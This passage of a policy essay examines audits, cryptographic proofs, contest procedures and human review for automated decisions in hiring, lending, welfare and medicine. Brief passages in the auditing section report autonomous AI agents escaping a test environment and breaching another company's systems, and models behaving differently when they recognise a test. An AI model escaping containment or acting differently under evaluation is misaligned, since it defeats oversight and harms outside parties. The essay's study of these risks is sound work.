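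Wright and colleagues explain that employers have a lot of freedom to decide whether their software counts as a covered tool, and one that decides it doesn't has nothing to publish. The scarcity of published audits therefore doesn't show that almost every employer was breaking the law. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer uses no such tool, has decided that the law doesn't cover it, or is ignoring the law. They call this "null compliance". Legislators could remove much of this doubt by requiring employers to file a short statement when they decide that a tool is exempt, as the EU requires of some providers.

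The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and could have asked employers directly. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the department's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) quotes the review's conclusion that enforcement was "ineffective". The reviewers found problems with how the department handled complaints and with the accuracy of its compliance checks. A compliance guide, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), reports that the Comptroller's staff found 17 possible violations among 32 companies, where the department had found one.

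According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the department agreed to adopt most of the recommendations. It also has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and more money and staff. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, predicts more aggressive enforcement. That prediction covers all of the department's work, not just hiring software, so it is weak evidence that employers now comply with Local Law 144.

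### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Employers and vendors that need an audit under Local Law 144 hire the auditor themselves, so the auditor has a reason to please a client who can hire another firm next year. One auditor awarded tools a "pass" on various standards, even where most applicants' demographic data were missing. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that firm had failed a tool. The firm may have been lenient, or clients may have chosen not to publish failed audits, and readers can't tell which from the published audits alone.

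A client can also influence the result without pressuring the auditor, by choosing the period, the pool of employers or the cut-off score that gives the best ratios. Gerchick and colleagues cite the term "discrimination-hacking" for this, by analogy with researchers who try many analyses and report the one that worked. They also noticed that some employers or auditors replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address, so the earlier results disappeared. They recommend that employers send every audit to the enforcing agency, which would keep them all in one public place. This would preserve published results, but to catch a bad audit that was never published, the agency would also need to know about each audit before it began.

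Casper and colleagues point to finance, where US law restricts auditors' conflicts of interest and an oversight board requires registered auditors to follow common standards. Companies pay their financial auditors too, so these rules limit the conflict but don't remove it. A regulator could go further by assigning the auditor and collecting the fee itself.

The audited company may also decide what the investigation covers. When autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers conducted the only outside investigation. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance, and they could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report. Even fully independent researchers could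 not have learned much about that model's behaviour without running it.

Language models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In its system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI reports more signs of such recognition (quoted in Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026).

### Committing to a rule in advance

Even a well-run audit can fail if the lender shows the auditor one formula and uses another on applicants. Kroll and colleagues propose using cryptography to guard against this while keeping the formula secret. Their method uses two tools, commitments and zero-knowledge proofs. A commitment is a short string of characters, computed from a file, that binds its maker to the file's contents without revealing anything about them. The maker holds an opening key and can later use it to prove what the file contained. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden information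 is true without revealing the information.

For our lender, the procedure would go like this:

1. Before accepting applications, the lender computes commitment A from its formula and the limit of 400, and publishes A with a reliable date.
2. When our applicant applies, it computes commitment B from her income of 40, debt ratio of 45 and one missed payment.
3. When it decides, it computes commitment C from the result, a score of 340 and a refusal.
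4. It produces a zero-knowledge proof that the rule in A, applied to the inputs in B, gives the result in C. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the formula.
5. If she challenges the refusal, a court can order the lender to reveal the formula and her inputs, and use the opening keys to check that they match A and B.

The lender can't invent a harsher rule after seeing her file, because A was already public. If it uses the same A for every applicant, outsiders also know that it scored them all by the same rule. That rule could still contain a hidden clause that takes 30 points off applicants from one district. Kroll and colleagues therefore suggest further proofs about the rule itself, for example that it uses only certain inputs, or that a score would have been the same if the applicant's sex had been different.

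Random decisions need an extra step. If the lender approves a random sample of applicants below 400, it could repeat the draw until a friend's name came up, and the final draw would look as random as any other. To prevent this, Kroll and colleagues propose computing each draw from a number the lender committed to long before, a number the applicant writes on the form, and an identifier that is hard to change, such as a social security number. Neither side alone can then control the result, and a reviewer can repeat the calculation.

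The procedure has limits that better cryptography won't remove. A lender can commit to nonsense or refuse to reveal what it committed to. A court would then know that the lender had misbehaved, but not what it was hiding, and might have to assume the worst. The proof also doesn't establish that the rule is lawful or sensible, or that the inputs are true, so it wouldn't reveal a mistyped debt ratio.

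#### How far the proofs scale

Our lender's formula needs three multiplications, a few additions and a comparison, so it is easy to prove. A language model performs billions of operations for each token, which until recently made proofs too slow to be practical. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that needed about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters.

Progress since then has been fast. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) reports proving a run of 4,096 tokens through a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor, or about 0.02 seconds per token. The proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and costs about 6.4 cents. But the proof isn't zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a secret model's weights. Sable therefore suits models whose weights are already public. It also proves the output of a modified model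 that uses only whole-number arithmetic. The modified model's top-ranked next token matched the original's 86.3 per cent of the time. A lender would have to make its real decisions with the modified model for the proof to apply to them.

FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026, hides the model's weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents it as a way for a provider to commit to a model and then prove that a response came from that model. Solberg, who has a rival system, describes results for a 400-billion-parameter model at about 111 tokens per second on one processor. By default, each proof checks a single token, the model's most likely continuation of a 1,024-token passage. That could be enough for a lender whose model reads a short file and answers "approve" or "refuse", but a letter of reasons would need the optional check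 of every token, which uses a looser criterion. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times what it takes to run the model.

Few companies would pay that much for a proof of every output, but they may not have to, because commitments are cheap and the proofs can come later. A lender could commit to each decision when making it, then produce proofs only for the refusals that applicants challenge and for a random sample that the auditor picks.

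## Contesting a decision

Even if an auditor finds nothing wrong with the lender's system, our applicant may have lost her loan because of a mistake in her file. Suppose the file still includes a debt she has repaid, so her debt ratio appears as 45 per cent instead of 30, and suppose the missed payment belongs to another customer with the same name. Her true score is 300 + 160 − 60 − 0 = 400, which is just enough.

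To get the refusal changed, she has to go through up to five steps. An explanation and the lender's test record give her different things at each:

| Step | From an explanation | From a test record |
|---|---|---|
| Learn that a system was used | A notice, if the law makes the lender send one unasked | At most a public register entry, if she knows where to look |
| Ask for reasons | The main factors and the figures on her file | Nothing about her |
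| Find an error | Figures to compare with her own papers | Proof that such errors happen, if the lender checked for them |
| Object to someone who can change the result | A specific statement for that person to confirm or correct | Little, unless her objection is to the rule itself |
| Appeal | A statement that a court's expert can test | Evidence on whether the rule works, if the court can obtain it |

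### A mistake in one file

The lender can pass every release condition and still make these two mistakes. The applicant needs to see the inputs to find them, and a letter that lists a debt ratio of 45 and one missed payment lets her find them in a few minutes.

Less informative letters could mislead her. Under Regulation B, her notice might give only two stock reasons, delinquency and excessive obligations. She would know that the missed payment was wrong, but with a real debt ratio of 30, she could easily believe that her debts were too high. A counterfactual without the figures on file might be worse. If the lender told her only that a debt ratio of 15 would have been enough, she might spend two years paying off debts to reach it, although she already qualifies at 30.

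She also has to find both errors. Each lowers her score by 30 points, so correcting only one raises it to 370, and she is refused again. A clerk who deletes the missed payment, reruns the formula and still gets a refusal may well close the complaint.

The clerk must also have the power to change the file. A clerk who may only check whether the software applied the formula properly will find that it did, because the formula does give a score of 340 for the incorrect data. If the data came from a credit agency, the applicant should also get the agency to correct its record, or the next lender will receive the same mistakes.

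### A rule that disadvantages a group

Now suppose that every file is accurate and the lender starts deducting 30 points from the score of anyone who has spent less than two years in their current job. A thousand women and a thousand men apply. Without the deduction, 700 of each would get a loan. With it, 650 men but only 500 women get one, because more of the women have recently returned to work.

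The lender has refused loans to 250 people because of the deduction, and each gets a letter giving their short time in the job as the reason. The letter is true. An applicant can confirm her start date from her employment contract, and the model approves her if a tester enters a longer time in the job. The reason also sounds like a sensible one for a lender to consider.

To notice the problem, someone has to compare the approval rates of 50 and 65 per cent. Someone also has to check whether people in new jobs default more often, because a deduction that predicts defaults well is easier to defend. No applicant has the data for either comparison.

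The letters become useful again once a court has struck out the deduction. The statistics show that 200 women were refused a loan because of it, but that another 300 would have been refused anyway. The lender's record of reasons and scores identifies which of them are owed a new decision.

### The Houston teachers

Public school teachers in Houston, Texas, received a lot of general information but could not check their own results. From 2011 the school district rated many of them with EVAAS, a statistical model from the software company SAS that compared their students' progress in tests with the state average. The district defined effectiveness by EVAAS scores and aimed to remove 85 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective.

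Teachers received an overview of the method, a guide to reading the report and a list of the students linked to them. According to the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), this was not enough for a teacher to verify or replicate a score. SAS kept its software secret even from the district, which never audited the results. Even the teachers' expert, who had far more access than any teacher, could not reproduce the scores.

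Correcting a known mistake was also difficult. The district told teachers that it would have to pay SAS to rerun the analysis for everyone, and that this could change all the other teachers' reports. Our lender, by contrast, can correct one file without affecting anyone else's score. Drafters should be wary of systems that score people relative to one another, because one person's successful objection may lower another's result.

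The court relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who were dismissed over drug tests although nobody could retest their urine samples. A description of the laboratory's methods had not been enough, because the controllers needed a chance to test the result themselves. The judge thought the teachers' argument was stronger in one respect, because there is no agreed way to measure good teaching, unlike detecting cocaine. He would not force SAS to disclose its secrets. He wrote that if a public agency's secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the secrets intact.

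The teachers lost a different argument, that the scores were too poor a measure for the district to use at all. One of their experts had accepted that EVAAS scores correlate with a teacher's effect on test results, and the judge held that the constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools". So evidence that the model worked on average was enough to defend its use, but a teacher could not use that evidence to check whether her own score was right.

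The May 2017 ruling only allowed the teachers' due process claim to continue. The parties settled that October (Education Week, 2017). According to the American Federation of Teachers, the settlement ended dismissals based on the scores, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard. A private lender's customers could not make the same claim, because the constitutional right to due process applies against the state.

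### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which claimed back welfare payments, shows how every step of contesting a decision can fail, though it used simple arithmetic and was hardly AI. Between 2015 and 2019, its software compared the income people had reported to the welfare agency with the income their employers had reported to the tax office. If someone did not explain a discrepancy, the software spread the employer's figure evenly over the period of work.

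Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and claimed benefits in the second half, when she had no job. If her employer had reported the whole year as the period of work, the software assigned A$1,000 of income to each of the year's 26 fortnights. It then calculated a debt as if she had earned money while on benefits.

According to the official inquiry, excerpted in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, the notices gave people a gross income figure for a period that might be wrong and left them to disprove it, sometimes with details from five years earlier. Before the scheme, staff had examined the file and asked employers for information themselves. Under the scheme, people who could not produce the details could face an automatic 10 per cent penalty on top of the debt.

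The woman's yearly income of A$26,000 was correct, but the software divided it wrongly, so seeing the inputs would not have been enough to contest the decision. She needed to know the calculation, and a lawyer needed to compare it with the social security law, which did not allow debts to be worked out that way.

A whistleblower inside the agency reported that staff were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence people had already supplied. If so, complaining to staff was of little use.

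Some people appealed and won, but the agency went on averaging incomes. First-level rulings by the Administrative Appeals Tribunal were private. According to The Canberra Times, the cases would have become public if either of the two departments involved had appealed against the rulings, but neither did. The New Daily (2023) reports that a commission lawyer questioned the manager of the appeals branch about a key ruling the manager had not read. The manager replied that her branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. An appeal could therefore cancel one person's debt without stopping the agency from calculating other people's debts the same way.

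The legal checks before the scheme began had also failed. In November 2014 the Department of Social Services received advice that averaging "did not accord with legislation", the legal magazine LSJ reports. The inquiry found no evidence that the department passed this advice on at the time to the Department of Human Services, which was developing the scheme. The proposal that went to a committee of ministers in March 2015 did not mention averaging, and promised that the way staff assessed income would not change. A pilot then suggested that 60 per cent of the planned interventions would produce probably inaccurate debts. The scheme went ahead because managers measured success by the number of reviews and the money saved.

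The government stopped basing debts solely on averaged income in November 2019. It repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommends remedies of both kinds. People should get a plain-language account of how an automated process works and a clear path to review. Independent experts should be able to examine the rules and algorithms, and the government should consider a body to audit them. The commission also recommends that the tribunal's successor publish important first-level decisions, and that officials attach to a proposal any advice on whether it needs a change in the law. The last two measures would have cost very little, and either might have exposed the problem years earlier.

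### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, alleges that he made more than 100 job applications to employers that screen candidates with Workday's AI software, and that none succeeded. He sued Workday in February 2023. Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*, reports that he and the other plaintiffs argue that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing staff, so the AI may reproduce old biases. Workday disputes this.

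Mobley's rejections alone can't show whether race, age or disability played a part, which only a comparison of groups can do. The plaintiffs cite testimony that people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and employers made more than 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. A person with those odds each time would get 100 rejections in a row less than once in 2,000 tries. Bad luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but Mobley may have applied for jobs with much longer odds.

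Judge Rita Lin has let the case proceed on the theory of disparate impact, under which a practice that looks neutral can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group. She rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate. In March 2026, she held that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims about age (HR Dive, 2026). In the same ruling, she dismissed one plaintiff's disability claim, with permission to amend it, because it contained no facts about how the software discriminated based on disability. Applicants would find it hard to supply such facts about software they have never seen. The amended complaint cited inputs such as gaps in employment and medical leave. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reported in June that a federal judge had refused to dismiss discrimination claims against the company.

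The plaintiffs can win as a group only if the court lets them sue as one. In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval to a collective age discrimination claim, even though the applicants had sought different jobs at different companies (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). More than 15,000 people have joined. On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked for wider classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on 10 November and also asked the court to break up the age collective. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

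Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the company's arguments:

- For the overwhelming majority of the 15,000, there is no evidence that the AI features scored or screened them.
- The data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages, so their expert did not analyse age. The expert also declined to give an opinion on causation.
- Each employer decides whom to reject and whether to switch the features on. The plaintiffs report the same outcomes from the 112 employers that had enabled one as from nearly 500 that had not.

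If Workday is right about the last point, the plaintiffs have a serious problem, because it suggests that the features made no difference. But Workday's point rests on declarations from plaintiffs, who experienced only rejection or silence, and it does not compare older applicants with younger ones.

The other two arguments show what applicants lose when no law requires anyone to tell them that a system scored them, or to record the data needed to compare groups. Workday told HR Dive that its tools are not trained to use or even identify characteristics such as age. ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* reports that the company also says it tests its products rigorously to confirm that they do not harm protected groups. Such a test requires data on each person's group. If Workday has results by age, they are the most relevant evidence in the case, and a duty to publish them would have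 spared both sides part of the past three years of litigation.

Private claims like Mobley's also matter more than they used to. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that in April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate impact when enforcing civil rights laws.

### How many people contest a decision

*Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the federation of consumer organisations BEUC, proposes that people in the EU request an explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act and, if it suggests a breach, complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85. A deployer that thinks it owes no explanation would have a short deadline to give reasons for refusing. BEUC gives no figures on how many people ask for explanations now.

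The disputes above offer some indirect evidence. Robodebt used averaged income mainly when people did not respond or could not supply the details, and the pilot suggested that this would happen in most cases. In Houston, the union identified 12 members the district had moved to dismiss over low scores. All 12 resigned, retired or accepted another post without going through termination proceedings, so none used the hearing that Texas law provides.

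US health insurance has better data, though many of its decisions involve no AI. The health policy organisation KFF found that people appealed about 12 per cent of Medicare Advantage plans' refusals of treatment requests in 2023, and that about 82 per cent of those appeals succeeded at least partly. This suggests that many people who would have won never appealed. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, though, so the share of all refusals that were wrong may be lower than 82 per cent.

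Better explanations might lead more people to object, but they could also lead fewer to object if they create the misplaced trust that Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel worry about. The 250 people our lender refused for their short time in a job might accept the decision more readily because the reason sounds fair.

Experiments on finding errors give mixed results. In one published in 2021, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Those who could see how the model worked were worse at correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. Vatsa and colleagues asked people to review computer access rules, and found that they did far better with a plain description of what the rules allowed. Neither experiment involved people checking their own files. Our applicant has an advantage with hers because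 she knows what she owes. A regulator could test this by sending volunteers refusal letters based on their real finances, with a few wrong figures added, and counting how many of the errors they notice.

### Who should carry the burden

In 2017 the legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale objected to relying on a right to explanation at all. They argued that most people lack the time, money and expertise to use such rights, so relying on them leaves the policing of algorithms to those least able to do it. Using these rights can take years, as it did for CK, who went to court over a phone contract.

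Gillis and Simons (2019) make a similar objection in *Explanation < Justification*. They hold that an institution is accountable only if it must justify its conduct to somebody who can impose a sanction when the justification is inadequate. An explanation gives our applicant the lender's rules, while a justification would have to show why the rules are as they are, including why the lender wanted them. Gillis and Simons want institutions to justify the design of their systems to regulators with the information and powers to judge it, instead of only explaining models to isolated individuals.

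That is the right approach to the deduction for new jobs, which no applicant could have exposed alone, but it does nothing about the repaid debt on our applicant's file. A regulator who examines the lender's design, data and test results has no reason to look up one customer's loans, and the applicant is the person most likely to know that the debt figure is wrong.

In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban accept that regulators should examine systems in advance, but argue that people should also have a right to contest decisions, modelled on due process. They distinguish contest procedures by whether the law sets detailed rules or only a general standard, and by whether it also gives people substantive rights to rely on. A detailed rule would be much more useful to our applicant. A bare right to "contest" a refusal lets the lender decide how long to take and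 who looks at the file. A detailed rule could give the lender 30 days to confirm or correct each disputed figure, rerun the score and send her the result, free of charge.

This answers part of Edwards and Veale's objection, since a cheap, quick procedure is less of a burden than a lawsuit. But some people will still never object, and the procedure helps them only if the lender has to act on what other people's complaints reveal. If our applicant proves that the lender confused her with a customer of the same name, the lender should search its records for other mix-ups of this kind. It can't count on the other customer to report the mistake, because the mistake removed a missed payment from his record.

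## Preventing harm

Even if the lender corrects our applicant's file within 30 days, she may by then have lost the flat she needed the money for. To prevent that, someone has to stop the wrong refusal before it goes out.

An explanation is supposed to prevent harm through a human reviewer. A clerk sees each proposed refusal with its reasons and overturns any refusal that looks wrong. In our applicant's case, the clerk would see a debt ratio of 45 per cent, find the record of the debt she has repaid, and correct the file. A conformity test checks the whole system before release. If a lender's formula fails the test, the lender may not use it, so it never produces a refusal.

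Explanation requirements work only if reviewers can recognise a bad output from the reasons given for it, and pre-release conformity tests work only if the system behaves in use roughly as it did in the test. Researchers have checked both assumptions and found that neither holds reliably.

### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

The best-known experiment on reviewers was published by Jabbour and colleagues in the medical journal JAMA in 2023. Regulatory guidance had called for explanations as a way to limit the damage from models' errors, and the researchers tested whether they did. The study is dated in one respect, because its explanations were highlighted areas on X-rays rather than text from a language model.

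The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read short cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They judged two cases without the model and six with its predictions. For three of those six, the researchers had deliberately biased the model. The researchers randomly chose 226 participants to see explanations with the predictions.

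| What the clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change from working alone |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 73.0% | |
| Standard model, no explanation | 75.9% | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanation | 77.4% | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, no explanation | 61.7% | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanation | 63.9% | −9.1 points |

The explanations recovered about 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost to the biased model. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the explanations may have had no effect. Even a gain of 7.2 points would leave more than a third of the loss. Because explanations were assigned at random, the comparison is causal, at least for written cases that had no consequences for a patient.

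The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the AI's explanations explicitly highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. An explanation can therefore be faithful enough to expose a fault and still not help the person who is supposed to catch it.

Experience gives some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones.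 A lender's clerk who has watched a formula get hundreds of files right is in a similar position when it gets one wrong.

### Do explanations add anything to the AI's answer?

Later studies have mostly found small effects. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 27 articles on tasks where people choose among fixed options. People who saw an AI's answer with an explanation did better than people who worked alone, but only slightly better than people who saw the answer without one. The second comparison covers 7,706 participants. Attributions, counterfactuals and examples did not differ significantly in their effect. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains. This is an association across studies, but it suggests the true benefit may be smaller than the pooled average.

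Two individual experiments show the same pattern:

- *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5 per cent alone, 87.7 per cent with the AI's prediction, and 88.5 per cent when they also saw which parts of the image had influenced it. The last step was not statistically significant.
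- In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants got 37.0 per cent right alone, 49.8 per cent after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8 per cent after seeing its explanation. Their confidence rose anyway.

In both experiments, the same people went through the stages in a fixed order, so the results can't fully separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of looking at the case again.

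In the second experiment, people also made the opposite mistake and rejected a lot of good advice. The researchers told participants that the AI was right about 76 per cent of the time, so anyone who simply copied it would have expected to do far better than 49.8 per cent. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) cites a meta-analysis which found that, on average, a human and an AI together do not outperform the better of the two. The paper attributes this to researchers paying too little attention to how people learn. If that is right, a clerk who later finds out which refusals were wrong should become a better reviewer than one who never does.

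#### Persuasive text from language models

A language model can write an explanation that is far more convincing than a highlighted X-ray. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) tested explanations of varying persuasiveness. People appeared to rely more on the AI's predictions when they saw the explanations, but their average accuracy did not meaningfully improve. Persuasive explanations also made their decision times longer and more variable.

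It may seem odd that people could follow a fairly accurate AI more often without becoming more accurate. Here is one way it can happen. Suppose our lender's formula proposes 100 refusals, of which 10 are wrong:

| | Without reasons | With persuasive reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals the clerk overturns | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Right refusals the clerk overturns | 9 of 90 | 7 of 90 |
| Correct final decisions | 86 of 100 | 86 of 100 |

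The clerk's accuracy is the same in both columns, but seven good applicants are denied loans instead of five when the reasons are persuasive. A rule that relies on reviewers to prevent harm should therefore require measuring how many bad outputs they catch, because average accuracy can hide a decline in that number.

#### A trial with radiologists

The most encouraging recent trial also used a language model. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 real cases each. It randomly assigned each radiologist to work alone or to see GPT-4's output in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short reasons, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

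| Format | Radiologists' accuracy, compared with working alone | GPT-4's own accuracy | How often radiologists gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it and its explanation were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | +5.0 points (not significant) | 75% | 30.6% |
| Ranked list | +2.5 points (not significant) | 65% for the first choice | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 80% | 30.4% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. The last column only weakly supports this, because radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often when they saw the reasoning as when they saw only the diagnosis. The reasoning may mainly have helped them accept correct diagnoses.

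Part of the gain may also come from GPT-4 being right more often when it reasoned step by step. The researchers still found an advantage for the reasoning after adjusting for whether the model was correct, but found no significant effect when they kept only cases in which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. In the step-by-step format, the model was wrong in only four of the 20 cases, too few to establish how well reasoning protects against errors.

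The ranked list is a warning for designers. It copies the way doctors normally work, by considering several possible diagnoses, and yet radiologists who saw it followed a wrong first choice most of the time. (The wrong cases were not the same for each format, so the gap between 80 and 30 per cent may be partly down to the cases.)

### When a reviewer can use the reasons

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to an AI more as its output gets harder to check independently. This is a correlation, but it fits the results above. An explanation helps a reviewer most when checking it takes less work than redoing the task.

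A reviewer can easily check a refusal by our lender's formula. If the reason is a missed payment, the clerk can open the payment record and see in a minute whether it belongs to this applicant. If a neural network refuses her because her spending resembles that of past defaulters, the clerk would have to reassess the whole application to judge whether that is a good reason. Similarly, a highlighted area on an X-ray shows a doctor where the model found its evidence, but the doctor still has to read the X-ray.

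Some experiments find that explanations help people reject wrong advice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, describes a study that varied whether a system's recommendations were correct. Clinicians who saw explanations were better overall at accepting the right recommendations and rejecting the wrong ones. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, people without medical training interpreted radiology reports. When their first judgement and the AI's prediction were both wrong, seeing the explanation moved them towards the correct answer, perhaps because a bad argument made them think again.

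The same 2026 review found 11 studies in which clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence, but three of those also found some over-reliance or bias, particularly when explanations seemed very reassuring or time was short. A clerk with 200 refusals to approve before lunch faces both reassuring explanations and a lack of time. The lender can measure the effect by slipping files with known errors into the pile and counting how many the clerk sends back.

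### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam left an unusually full record of a system that a test did stop. The main account is the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), from a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw.

In 2019 the city began to design Smart Check, a model that would select welfare applications for investigation. Caseworkers were selecting them at the time, and more than half of the resulting investigations found no wrongdoing. An investigation can delay an applicant's payments, and investigators may demand bank records or visit the applicant's home. The city wanted fewer investigations, with a larger share of them justified. It also projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

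The developers trained an explainable boosting machine, the kind of readable model described earlier, on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 inputs, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits. They left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid inputs that could stand in for ethnicity, such as postcodes.

#### What the tests found

In its fairness test, the city counted the people whom the model wrongly flagged and divided them by all applicants in their group. Lighthouse Reports, which analysed the model and results that the city supplied, shows how much depended on that choice. These are its figures for the first version:

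| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants by the city's measure, but against Dutch applicants by the measure in the last row. The city's measure compared how likely applicants were to be wrongly flagged, and non-Dutch applicants were about 30 per cent more likely to be. The city preferred this measure because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly.

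The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they had biases of their own. It then reweighted the training data. Among past applicants who had deserved investigation, the developers gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to the others, and did the reverse among those who had not. The results changed at each stage:

| Stage | Who was more likely to get a wrong flag |
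|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Women and Dutch nationals |
| First model, 2022 | Men (by 14%), non-Dutch nationals (by about 30%), people with a non-Western nationality (almost twice as likely) |
| Reweighted model, before the pilot | Almost no gap by nationality; the gap for men remained |
| Pilot, 2023 | Women (by 22%) and Dutch nationals |

In the city's internal tests before the pilot, the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. According to its entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, the model also treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. A council of benefit recipients and their advocates had objected, partly because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, but the city went ahead with the pilot.

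#### What the pilot found

The pilot ran for a few months in 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 real applications. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had but was hardly any better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also returned, in the opposite direction. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project, although its manager had wanted another 12 months to improve the model.

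The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte. It warns that the first figure is rough because existing staff did much of the work. The pilot also harmed some applicants, since wrong flags could lead to real investigations, whereas wrong flags in the earlier test had no consequences for applicants.

This worked fairly well as a way to prevent harm. A pilot of this size can have wrongly flagged a few hundred people at most, unless the model was far worse than in the tests, and Amsterdam acted on a bad result, which the managers of Robodebt did not. The readable model made much less difference. Staff could see which data had led to a flag, and an enforcement officer was supposed to check each flagged application before anyone investigated it. But the city found the bias by comparing groups, as the lender in the last section would have to do with its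 deduction for new jobs.

After Amsterdam stopped the model, the city went back to caseworkers, who by its own analysis were biased against women and Dutch nationals. A release condition that compares a new system only with perfection can reject it even when the existing process is worse.

#### Why the result changed

The pilot failed partly because of distribution shift, a difference between the cases a system was tested on and those it handles in use. More than half of the past cases in the training data had deserved investigation, but caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people in practice.

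A difference like that can ruin a system's results even if the system works exactly as before. Take a model that flags 80 per cent of bad applications and 10 per cent of good ones:

| Per 1,000 applications | Half are bad | 7% are bad |
|---|---|---|
| Bad applications flagged | 400 | 56 |
| Good applications flagged | 50 | 93 |
| Flags that are wrong | 11% | 62% |

Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold could easily have prevented the excess flags. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and nobody has established its cause. The pilot was a single trial with no parallel comparison group, so it shows that the model failed but not which change would have prevented the failure.

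### Epic's sepsis model

In Amsterdam, a pilot revealed the problem before full release. In the US, hospitals adopted a model for predicting sepsis before independent researchers discovered its weaknesses. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which sells software for patient records, released the model in 2018. It scores each patient's risk, and hundreds of hospitals installed it.

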